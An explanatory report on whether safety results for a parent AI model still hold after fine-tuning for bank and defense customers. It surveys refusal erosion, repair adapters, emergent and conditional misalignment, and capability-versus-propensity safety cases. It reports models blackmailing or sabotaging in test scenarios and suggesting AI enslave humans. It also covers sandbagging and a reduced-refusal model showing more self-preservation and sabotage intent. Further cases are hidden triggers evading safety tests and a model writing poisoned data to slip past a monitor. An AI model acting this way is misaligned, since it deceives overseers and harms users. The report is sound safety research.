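Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public instruction set. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. They then tested each model on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. After four passes through Dolly, a Llama model could fulfill 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

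Some of that spread comes from the testing. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When the researchers gave the same model the same requests five times, its score varied between runs, generally more for fine-tuned models than for their parent models. One fine-tuned Llama model answered a request for abuse of Asian students with a reprimand, then wrote the abuse on another attempt. Raising the temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

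Even so, harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that the effect is real in these models, but a single run gives a poor estimate of its size.

The choice of benchmark and judge can even reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 requests from several benchmarks. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of plainly malicious requests from the BeaverTails collection, so a supplier could honestly report either result.

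Two automated judges also showed opposite trends for Llama-3.2-1B. Between the first and fifth passes through Alpaca, one judge found that the model's responses became less harmful, while the other found that the model complied more. Both can be true, since a model may answer a bad request in a harmless way. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to aim at a relative. The model produced a bland remark about the economy, and the evaluator counted this as fulfilling the request.

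Some apparent safety failures only reflect a change in the format of a model's answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen models on science questions with multiple-choice answers, and the models began replying to safety questions with single letters too. The judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help, and the measured harmfulness of one model rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Business variants that sort documents or fill in forms could easily produce the same false alarm. The researchers recommend measuring whether answers are coherent as well as safe, and suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the model uses in deployment.

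They also found cases where fine-tuning improved safety. The same Qwen parent model went from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on mathematics. In most of their runs, safety worsened in the first pass or two and then recovered, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw harmfulness stay high or keep climbing. The reason for the recovery is unknown.

Two groups tested Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, but their results are hard to compare. Guo and colleagues measured 44.8% attack success after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured 6.9% harmful responses after mathematics training, up from 5.1%. The groups used different training data, requests and judges, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which difference matters most. For a customer, a percentage from a fine-tuning study is useful mainly for comparing models within that study.

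### Repairing accidental damage

Most proposed remedies assume that whoever fine-tunes the model wants it to keep refusing harmful requests. The simplest is to mix safety examples into the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 500 safety examples reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and 1,000 examples did no better than 500.

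Retraining refusals afterward worked much better for Guo and colleagues, who needed only the 10 to 50 examples described above. It did little harm to most scores on tests of knowledge and reading, though one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. These tests don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, which is the usual side effect of heavy refusal training. The bank would want to check for that before relying on this repair.

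Another approach is to limit how fine-tuning can change the weights. Plain LoRA does this to some degree, but its protection weakened as the training data grew. Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a training rule that discourages large changes in the first few tokens, and separately trained models to recover when an answer began badly. SafeLoRA estimates which weight changes came from the original safety training, then corrects the LoRA add-on where it departs from them.

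Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA and got mixed results. On a set of science questions, its safest setting reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 74.1% to 67.7% and barely changed its harmfulness, which was already low. On the same questions, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model lost 10 points of accuracy and became slightly more harmful. On mathematics, the method improved both safety and accuracy for the Qwen models. A developer would have to test it on each variant to learn its effect.

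Reusable adapters are small add-ons meant to avoid repeating the whole safety repair for every customer. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) took a safe model, weakened the safeguards in a copy of it, and trained an adapter that restored the copy's safe behavior. They kept only the parts of the adapter in the layers that reacted most strongly to harmful requests. Developers can attach these parts to other fine-tuned models with the same architecture after using a few safety examples to adjust one number for each selected layer.

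Tests of SafeGene covered five models, each fine-tuned for four tasks such as sorting news stories. The average attack success rate was 32.21% before fine-tuning, 39.91% after it and 28.44% with the SafeGene adapter. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%. On one Qwen model, SafeGene reduced attack success from 47.5% to 33.8%, while SafeLoRA and two other methods reduced it to between 36.8% and 40.6%.

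The adapter more than made up for the average loss, but by one judge's count the repaired models still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the requests. A second judge counted only 80 harmful answers in 2,400 responses from the fine-tuned Qwen model, about 3%, and 11 with the adapter. SafeGene helped by both judges' counts, but their estimates of how unsafe the model is differ by a factor of ten or more. Wang and colleagues tested only single text requests, so it is unknown whether the repair survives a long conversation or the use of software tools.

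A patch applied after fine-tuning needs no training. Han and Takahashi extract a safety direction from the original model and turn it into a small change to the weights, which a customer can attach to a fine-tuned version and later remove. On the Llama models in their audit, the patch raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss of 4.9, with little change in excessive refusals or general ability. On the Qwen models, the safety gains came with worse results on those other two measures.

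Patches and adapters are attractive to a bank that has bought a fine-tuned model without its training data. But attaching one changes the weights again, so the bank would need to repeat its safety tests.

### Building safety in during pretraining

Developers can also put safety material into pretraining instead of adding it at the end. For a model called SafeLM, researchers rephrased moderately unsafe web pages with more context and turned the worst into refusals or educational articles. Because this material is present throughout training, the model's safe behavior may depend less on shallow refusal training at the end.

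In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM to teach an ordinary pretrained model of the same size, 1.7 billion weights. The student wrote responses to safety prompts, and the researchers used SafeLM's predictions to correct it token by token. Later fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the average success rate of attacks on the student by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for a model with conventional safety training.

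So the student lost less than half as much, but it did lose some. Safety pretraining also reduces ability. The teacher averaged 27.4% on tests of general ability and the student 48.2%, so Shang and colleagues wanted to transfer the teacher's safety without its other traits. If safety couldn't be transferred, a developer would have to pretrain a new model from scratch, which few would do for one customer. Shang and colleagues also applied the method to larger Llama students.

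### Resisting deliberate removal

These repairs offer little protection against someone who wants the refusals gone. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the safety examples, detach the adapter or train the model again after the repair. Henderson and colleagues reported that a handful of harmful examples and very little money were enough to override most of the guardrails on two major models of 2023. They concluded that no existing mitigation could guarantee prevention. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their patch withstands attackers who adapt to it or have access to the weights. Shang and colleagues' 5-point result concerns training on mathematics, so it does not show how safety pretraining would fare against a determined attacker.

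A developer that hosts the model and runs the fine-tuning has more control. It can inspect the customer's data, add safety examples that the customer cannot remove, and refuse to release a model that fails a test. Inspection has limits, because harmless data can also cause damage, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that some damaging data passed every filter they tried. They also showed that a malicious customer could hide harmful behavior behind a trigger, so that the model still did well on a standard safety test. A test that finds accidental damage may therefore miss harmful behavior that a customer has deliberately hidden.

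A different kind of defense is to keep the model from learning dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering this information out of the pretraining data to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it could not explain how even after someone removed its refusals. The developer could then make an inability argument, which is that the model lacks the knowledge to help. This argument is more likely to hold after fine-tuning than one based on trained refusals, provided that the new data does not supply the missing knowledge.

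Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works best when the knowledge is hard to find, because an attacker who has the right documents might supply them through further training or paste them into a request. Filtering does little against fraud or harassment, which need no rare expertise. Customers with a legitimate need, such as the CDC or another public health agency, may also want the filtered material, and the inability argument would no longer hold for a variant that restored it.

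### From small models to frontier models

The experiments on open-weight models described here mostly used models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Guo and colleagues say it is an open question whether the largest models are equally fragile. The evidence about opening words comes from older chat models that answered immediately. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and their refusals may depend less on the first few words.

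A developer fine-tuning its own frontier model also has advantages that these researchers lacked. It has the original safety data and can train on it together with the customer's data, or it can start from an earlier checkpoint and repeat the safety training at the end. So the 75.4% for Llama is not a reliable forecast for Claude Gov or for a variant that OpenAI made itself.

The closest public evidence comes from Fraser and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service in 2025. Training on either Alpaca or Dolly made the model less harmful than the original, whereas fine-tuning had made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful in 2023. The service's log recorded a safety evaluation, so OpenAI had evidently added protections. This result is encouraging for hosted fine-tuning, but GPT-4o-mini was one of OpenAI's smaller models, and the researchers could not see what the protections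 were.

They could not tell whether OpenAI had preserved the refusals in the weights or was catching harmful requests with a filter while the model ran. A bank that uses the hosted service benefits either way, but a ministry that runs the weights on its own closed network would lose any protection that came from OpenAI's filters.

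## If one rule is changed on purpose, does other behavior change too?

When the fictional developer retrains its model for the defense ministry, both expect only the model's military refusals to change. The model should still refuse to help with fraud, for instance, and report its own mistakes honestly. Training does not guarantee this, because the model may learn something broader than the rule its developer intended.

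A model with one rule changed might also stop refusing requests on other subjects. Its general character might also change, so that it deceives users or volunteers malicious advice. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, and a model can have one without the other.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence of a change in character comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about the flaws.

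The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the journal's publisher. It also gave misaligned (malicious or dangerous) answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

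They also ran two controls. Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when users asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. So the flawed code alone did not seem to cause the problem. The researchers suggested that the stated purpose provided an explanation for the model's answers that did not involve malicious intent.

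Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the model trained on insecure code still mostly refused harmful requests. A developer who checked only the refusal rate could therefore miss a serious change in the model's character.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only half a billion weights (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*). Small models trained on three new datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and still wrote coherently 99% of the time. The earlier figures were 6% and 69%.

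### A persona inside the model

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a likely mechanism by which changing one behavior changes others. The researchers fine-tuned models to give wrong answers in one field at a time. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank.

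The researchers then examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into patterns that people can often interpret. One pattern became notably more active after training on incorrect answers than after training on correct ones. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "misaligned persona." Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned. Suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely in those trained on insecure code but less in those trained on bad legal information.

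On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens whichever kind would have written the new examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes work by Soligo and colleagues on why fine-tuning on one task changes behavior on others. They found that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehavior confined to one task and fits the training data better.

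If this is right, the effect of the ministry's training data depends on what sort of person would write it. Accurate answers to an officer's questions might suggest a competent military analyst, while the same answers given to anyone who asks might suggest someone who does not care who gets hurt. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used military data.

Changing one rule may also affect other behavior more when a variant is made from a model without safety training. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, a helpful-only version became more misaligned than one trained to refuse harmful requests.

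### Permissions explained in the training data

The result of the legitimate-purpose control is encouraging for the ministry. The ministry's developer could write training examples that state who is asking and why the answer is allowed, for example that the user is a cleared analyst on a closed network. With that context, the answers would be weaker evidence of malice for the model to generalize from.

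However, a retest found that models trained on the control data could also give misaligned answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same legitimate-purpose data and got almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they put the same questions inside a request about class materials, with an assurance that it was "for legitimate purposes only," 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both wordings, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

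Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In a defense variant, analysts' prompts would regularly contain the phrases and document formats that mark a request as authorized. A standard safety test would leave these out and could miss the misalignment. Anthropic's usual safety tests, which it says it ran on Claude Gov, would detect conditional misalignment only if they included prompts like the customer's own.

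Developers sometimes use explained permissions as a safety measure. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training examples, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this substantially lowers emergent misalignment, and suggests that the instruction works by "explaining away" the apparent bad intent.

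Suppressed behavior can return when a prompt repeats the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for false answers. When they gave it other questions with the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly bring back suppressed behavior produce activations close to those of the training context. This might help testers choose which prompts to try.

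*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that explaining the behavior at an earlier stage of training also reduced misalignment outside the training subject, but only from 41% to 17%.

A developer has good reason to explain a permission in the training data, but the explanation may confine a problem to authorized prompts rather than prevent it.

### Relaxing refusals on one subject

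The experiments above trained models on bad answers, but the ministry wants the model to stop refusing certain requests. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They trained two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, to make each model's own refusals on one subject less likely. The subject was cybersecurity in one experiment and a broad category called safety in another, which used requests from general collections of harmful prompts.

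The table gives the percentage of test requests that each model refused.

| Subject of request | Mistral: original | Cybersecurity relaxed | Safety relaxed | Qwen: original | Cybersecurity relaxed | Safety relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
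| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |

Relaxing the cybersecurity rule had modest effects on refusals in most other subjects, but Mistral's safety refusals fell by 30 points. Relaxing the broad safety category weakened refusals on nearly every subject. The comparison between a narrow and a broad change is cleaner for Mistral, because the researchers also switched to full fine-tuning for Qwen's safety experiment.

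Mushtaq and colleagues looked for a way to predict the spread. Before the change, Mistral's activations for cybersecurity requests were most similar to those for safety requests, while its activations for safety requests overlapped with those for every other subject. This pattern matches the losses in the table. It is weak evidence because only two subjects were relaxed, but a developer could make the same measurement with little effort before deciding which refusals to retest first.

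Including examples of refusals on the other subjects in the training was fairly effective at limiting the damage. The best result came from a version of Mistral fine-tuned on compliant answers to safety requests. With the added refusals, it refused 96% of requests in the bias test, about the same as the original model, compared with 45% without them. Its safety refusals remained low at 27.7%. The method worked less well on Qwen, whose bias refusals recovered only to 85%.

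The paper calls these losses emergent misalignment, but it measured only refusals. A model can refuse fewer requests without becoming deceptive or malicious, and the table cannot show whether these models became either.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), the defense contractor EdgeRunner AI reports results for a military model it built from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they expected models to refuse. The model answered 3% of them. After the company altered the weights to suppress refusals, the model answered 69.5%.

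Refusals of the non-military requests the company used for calibration also fell, from about 95% to 57%. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, dropped by 13%. A more heavily altered version answered 93% of the veterans' questions but refused only 10% of the non-military requests. The company had aimed the procedure at refusals in general, so these results do not show that a properly targeted change would affect other behavior as much. Even so, the method removed many of the other safety behaviors that FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to keep.

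Tightening a rule can also have side effects. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests for political persuasion. The model became safer on other subjects but also refused more legitimate requests. Adding pairs of similar requests to the training, one harmful and one legitimate, cut wrongful refusals near the line between them from 49% to between 3% and 8%. The ministry might benefit from such pairs, for example a targeting question from an authorized analyst and a similar one from someone planning a murder.

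### Whether reasons generalize better than rules

A developer can teach a model an amended specification through examples of the new behavior alone, or through examples and the reasons for the change. Anthropic has compared these approaches, though for teaching good behavior in general rather than a relaxed rule.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Further training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved properly only reduced the rate to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%.

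Another dataset did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It consisted of users asking for advice on their own ethical dilemmas, which looked quite unlike the test scenarios. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

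Other work gives some evidence that training one behavior can change others. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models so that their stated principles matched their behavior, and the match also improved for principles left out of training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmless requests when they learned from explanations without stock refusal phrases.

This is decent evidence that reasons generalize further than bare examples, but that could be a drawback when the reason supports an exception. If the developer teaches the model that it may discuss targeting because its users have lawful authority, that reason might help the model distinguish an analyst from a criminal. But the model might also apply it to domestic surveillance or to hiding its errors from auditors, which the ministry never asked for. A rule taught without a reason might affect other behavior less,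 since it gives the model less to generalize from.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on scenarios like those in the test lowered the test score without improving behavior on other measures. A developer who trains a variant on the customer's acceptance test would therefore make that test much less informative. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Newer models may differ, but a customer who renames its assistant in the system prompt should probably test it under the new name.

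### The case that narrow changes stay narrow

Developers routinely change models on purpose, and most of these changes probably do not make a model malicious. The dramatic results come mainly from training on data that researchers designed to be bad. OpenAI found no misalignment when it fine-tuned models on correct answers in the same fields.

Even some questionable training data has had no measurable effect on a model's other behavior. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, an online post about the Pentagon's demands, describes a test on a model with 6.9 billion weights, using three sets of 3,000 examples of poor advice. After training on examples that strongly disregarded privacy, the model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. The rate was 0.25% with milder privacy examples, the same as for the original model, and zero with examples of rash autonomous action.

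The post concludes that training models for mass surveillance could make them misaligned. The evidence is thin, because the examples are of bad advice to users, such as not turning on two-factor authentication, which is quite different from surveillance work for an agency.

Emergent misalignment also seems easy to reverse. OpenAI brought the misalignment score of the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code back to 0% by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment remained after a similar repair with 10,000 ordinary conversations. When they asked for answers in a coding format, 0.41% were misaligned, which is ten times the rate for ordinary prompts but far below the rate before the repair.

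Some critics think the reported rates are inflated. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* points out that a model trained on fiction may answer in a fictional style, which a judge model then marks as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that rates depend on the dataset, model and training setup, and that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. It calls for comparing models with ones given matched harmless training, and for checking separately whether the model has simply become less capable.

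These objections are fair, and they make a catastrophic change in the ministry's variant look unlikely. They are less reassuring about small effects that appear only under certain conditions, which ordinary tests often miss.

### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published experiment appears to have relaxed a rule the way a government variant would, by permitting one class of requests for authorized users, and then measured both refusals and character. The studies of refusals did not measure malice or deception, and the studies of emergent misalignment trained models on bad answers rather than on answers that a relaxed rule would permit.

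A direct test would train several variants of one safety-trained parent model. One would learn to answer military requests from examples alone, and another from the same examples with the user's authority and the reasons stated. A third would also see refusals of similar requests that remain forbidden. A control would be trained on an equal amount of harmless military text, with no rule change, to separate the effect of the new permission from the accidental damage any fine-tuning can do. Researchers would need to train each version several times, since safety scores can vary considerably with the random seed.

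They would then measure refusals of the permitted requests, of forbidden requests on closely related subjects such as nerve agents, and of requests on distant subjects such as fraud. They would also test the model's honesty, its acceptance of human oversight, and how it behaves when it works alone with software tools. They would have to run each test with a plain prompt, the ministry's system prompt, and rewordings of that system prompt.

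If the explained variant matched the control everywhere except on the permitted requests, developers would have evidence that they can contain such a change. If it matched only under the plain prompt, the explanation would only have hidden the problem. Academic groups could run a version of this experiment on open-weight models, perhaps starting with the 1,047 synthetic military questions that FitzGerald and colleagues have released. Only a frontier model's developer, or someone with similar access, could run it on that model.

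### Training data from the customer

In the cases so far, the developer has chosen the training data. A customer may want to supply its own, such as past intelligence reports or sample answers written by its staff. The developer would normally screen this material before using it.

Screening can fail against a determined adversary. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to make a small experimental model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those that screen the company's real training data. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The test favored the attacker, because Claude could practice against the monitor and Anthropic has other defenses besides screening. An ordinary customer would not have access to the monitor and is very unlikely to produce such data by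 accident.

Screening also examines the customer's data separately from the other data the developer will add, so it can miss effects that appear only when the two are combined. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with a harmless habit, answering in German. Training a model only on examples meant to pass on the habit had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 similar but clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained a particular name, and never with other names.

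The same thing happened with misalignment. Training examples of a model gaming its tests, each with an instruction permitting it, had little effect by themselves. Mixed with clean examples, they raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7% but did not change the rate under an ordinary prompt. Clarke and colleagues think the model learns to connect the bad behavior with the instruction by contrast with the clean examples. The main results come from small models, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown.

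A defense variant's training data could easily have this structure, with a statement of authority in the military examples but not in the ordinary ones. If the military examples were flawed, the ordinary ones could help teach the model to link the flaw to the statement of authority.

This complicates the advice to mix safety examples into a customer's data. Clean examples strengthened the trigger most when they resembled the bad ones in task and format, while unrelated instruction data weakened it but didn't fully remove it. Adding general safety examples is therefore still reasonable, but the developer has to use the customer's own prompts to test the model trained on the final mixture, and test again if the mixture changes.

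## Which safety results for the parent model still hold for a variant?

Some results in the safety report that the bank and the ministry received still apply to their variants. Which ones apply depends on the kind of claim, because the same change to the weights can leave a capability result valid but make a refusal result useless.

### Capability ceilings

A capability ceiling is a limit on what anyone can get a model to do. For example, a model may be unable to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The parent model's ceiling still holds for a variant provided that the developer measured it on a helpful-only version, or otherwise kept refusals from lowering the score, and that the variant has gained no relevant skill, data or tools.

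If refusals lowered the parent model's score on a test, the ministry's variant could score higher because it refuses less. The condition about skill, data and tools covers more than fine-tuning, since a model can also gain ability from documents it can search or software it can operate. The bank's documents won't add to its assistant's knowledge of chemistry, but connecting the assistant to the bank's payment system would let it move money, which the tests of the parent model may not have covered.

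A ceiling on the parent model's capabilities is fairly likely to hold for a variant, because fine-tuning often reduces a model's general ability and a less capable variant is still under the ceiling.

The parent model's safety results are less likely to hold for a variant if the parent was already close to the danger level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an example from tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule this out, and the model scored 0.613. The company still concluded that the model fell short, partly because none of the 16 staff members it surveyed thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months. With so little margin, even a modest gain from fine-tuning could change that conclusion.

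### Refusals and propensities

Results about refusals and other propensities do not carry over to a variant without new tests. Training on a hundred harmless examples was enough to ruin one small model's refusals, and relaxing one rule can weaken others. Anthropic describes alignment in its own models as "very sensitive to the details of finetuning" and says that its argument therefore "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models."

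Anthropic has published one brief evaluation of Claude Gov, in the same report. According to the evaluation, Anthropic made the version then in use by lightly fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse less in classified government settings. The company assumed that its earlier evidence about capabilities and behavior during training would be much the same for the variant, and that this would also be true, to a lesser extent, of its evidence about internal states. It retested only behavior, with an automated audit in which one model plays the user and another scores the responses.

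Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. This sometimes went beyond the behaviors Anthropic had meant to change, and the company thinks the lower-refusal behavior may have generalized. Measures of deception and sabotage showed little or no change. Character traits got slightly worse but stayed within the range of earlier models.

This is the closest public evidence on what happens when a developer relaxes a rule for a government. It suggests that the loss of refusals can spread without the model becoming less honest. But Anthropic gives no figures and had no control model trained on harmless government text. It also used a somewhat simpler version of its audit because of "infrastructure limitations," though it believes this version was not importantly less capable.

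The same report assesses a reduced-refusal version of Claude Opus, which Anthropic uses internally. That version changed more. It was much more permissive when judging other models' cooperation with harmful requests, and it scored modestly higher on measures of deception, self-preservation and sabotage-related intent, though still within the very low range of recent models. It was also significantly more cooperative when a system prompt said it had already copied its weights out of the company.

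The assumption that capability evidence carries over to Claude Gov seems reasonable for most subjects. But Anthropic advertised the first Claude Gov models as better at interpreting cybersecurity data and at some languages. If the newer version has similar improvements, Anthropic would need to measure those capabilities again.

### Filters, hosting and process

Test results for a parent model's filters hold for a variant only if the variant runs the same filters with the same settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where the filters gave chats no protection because they were off, however well they had performed in tests.

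Keeping the same filters may not be enough if the weights have changed. Fine-tuning alters the internal activations that Anthropic's cybersecurity probe reads, so a probe built for the parent model could miss harmful requests in the bank's assistant. We know of no published test of this, but it would be easy to check by running the same flagged and harmless requests through both models. A filter that reads only text should be less affected.

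Results about weight security still hold if the variant stays on the same infrastructure under the same controls. If the customer hosts it, evidence that the weights are secure has to come from the customer's network and staff. A stolen copy of the ministry's variant would be more immediately useful to a criminal than one of the general-access model, though perhaps only slightly, since a thief could cheaply retrain either.

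Claims about the process a parent model went through hold for a variant only if the developer repeated that process for the variant. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 included a full alignment assessment, while the assessment it published for Claude Gov was lightweight. That may have been a sensible use of effort, but a customer should not assume that the parent's system card describes what was done for the variant.

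### "Cannot" and "will not"

Which of the parent model's safety results still hold for a variant depends largely on whether the safety argument relies on what the model cannot do or on what it will not do. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the difference with a robber who fails to steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or unwilling to steal (trustworthiness).

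Now suppose someone tells all three robbers that stealing is allowed. The infant still can't steal the diamond, and the prisoner is still in jail. The third robber might now steal it, because only the rule against stealing prevented the theft. Likewise, evidence that a model is safe because it cannot do X still applies after its rules change. If the evidence showed only that the model will not do X, it no longer supports that claim about the variant, though the claim may still be true.

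This inference is sound only if the model really lacks the capability. Besides refusing, a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. This is Anthropic's main concern about the reduced-refusal models it uses for capability tests. Anthropic saw no legible evidence of sandbagging and thinks it very unlikely, but says it is hard to test for directly in many domains. A capability ceiling therefore depends partly on a claim about propensity, that the model was trying.

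One of the four main claims in Anthropic's February argument about sabotage is that Opus 4.6 lacks the ability to undermine the alignment assessment. If that holds for the parent model, it probably also holds for a lightly modified variant that is no better at deception. The developer can then keep trusting the assessment method, but it still has to run the assessment on the variant.

### The growing reliance on "will not"

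*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on systems lacking dangerous capabilities, and that developers would need other arguments once their systems crossed capability thresholds. This is happening at Anthropic. In a February 2026 update on its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

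In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not substitute for the specialists needed to create novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for previous models. It thinks the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." Protection against those actors therefore has to come mostly from the safeguards and from control over who gets the model.

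The February argument about sabotage had four main claims, two of which were about limits on the model's abilities. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims on the same subject, and only the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is mainly about ability. Most of the others are that the models are unlikely to be seriously misaligned or that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Counting headings is a crude measure, but it shows a clear shift away from relying on limits to the models' abilities.

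One supporting claim in August is that the training processes used on the covered models probably did not produce hidden, pervasive misalignment. A variant has had further training, so the claim does not cover it until someone reviews that training too.

The evidence for "will not" is also mixed. In another 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported observing a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, though it did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. Anthropic said that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents that occurred during cybersecurity tests, but that Claude should still "behave appropriately when other layers fail." The Next Web reports that the company later raised its misalignment risk rating because of such incidents, but maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low."

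As models improve, a variant can inherit less of its parent's safety case, because more of that case concerns behavior that further training can change. In February, however, Anthropic still relied entirely on its models' limited capabilities to argue that they would not cause a catastrophe by automating research.

### What Anthropic's framework requires for modified models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It says that a safety case addressing misaligned models in high-stakes settings may at first rely heavily on capability limits, but will later need some combination of restrictions, monitoring and evidence about propensity.

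The policy is vague about special-purpose versions. Its regular risk reports must cover all publicly deployed models and any models used inside the company that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. A model delivered only to government agencies does not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic may add other models voluntarily, and it expects to analyze similar models together "to avoid redundancy" and to justify each grouping.

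In the February report's argument about sabotage, Anthropic expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model to need at least a partial repeat of the alignment audit and capability assessment. It exempts very small "patch" runs that use less than 5% of the computing power used in the model's original fine-tuning, provided there is good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behavior.

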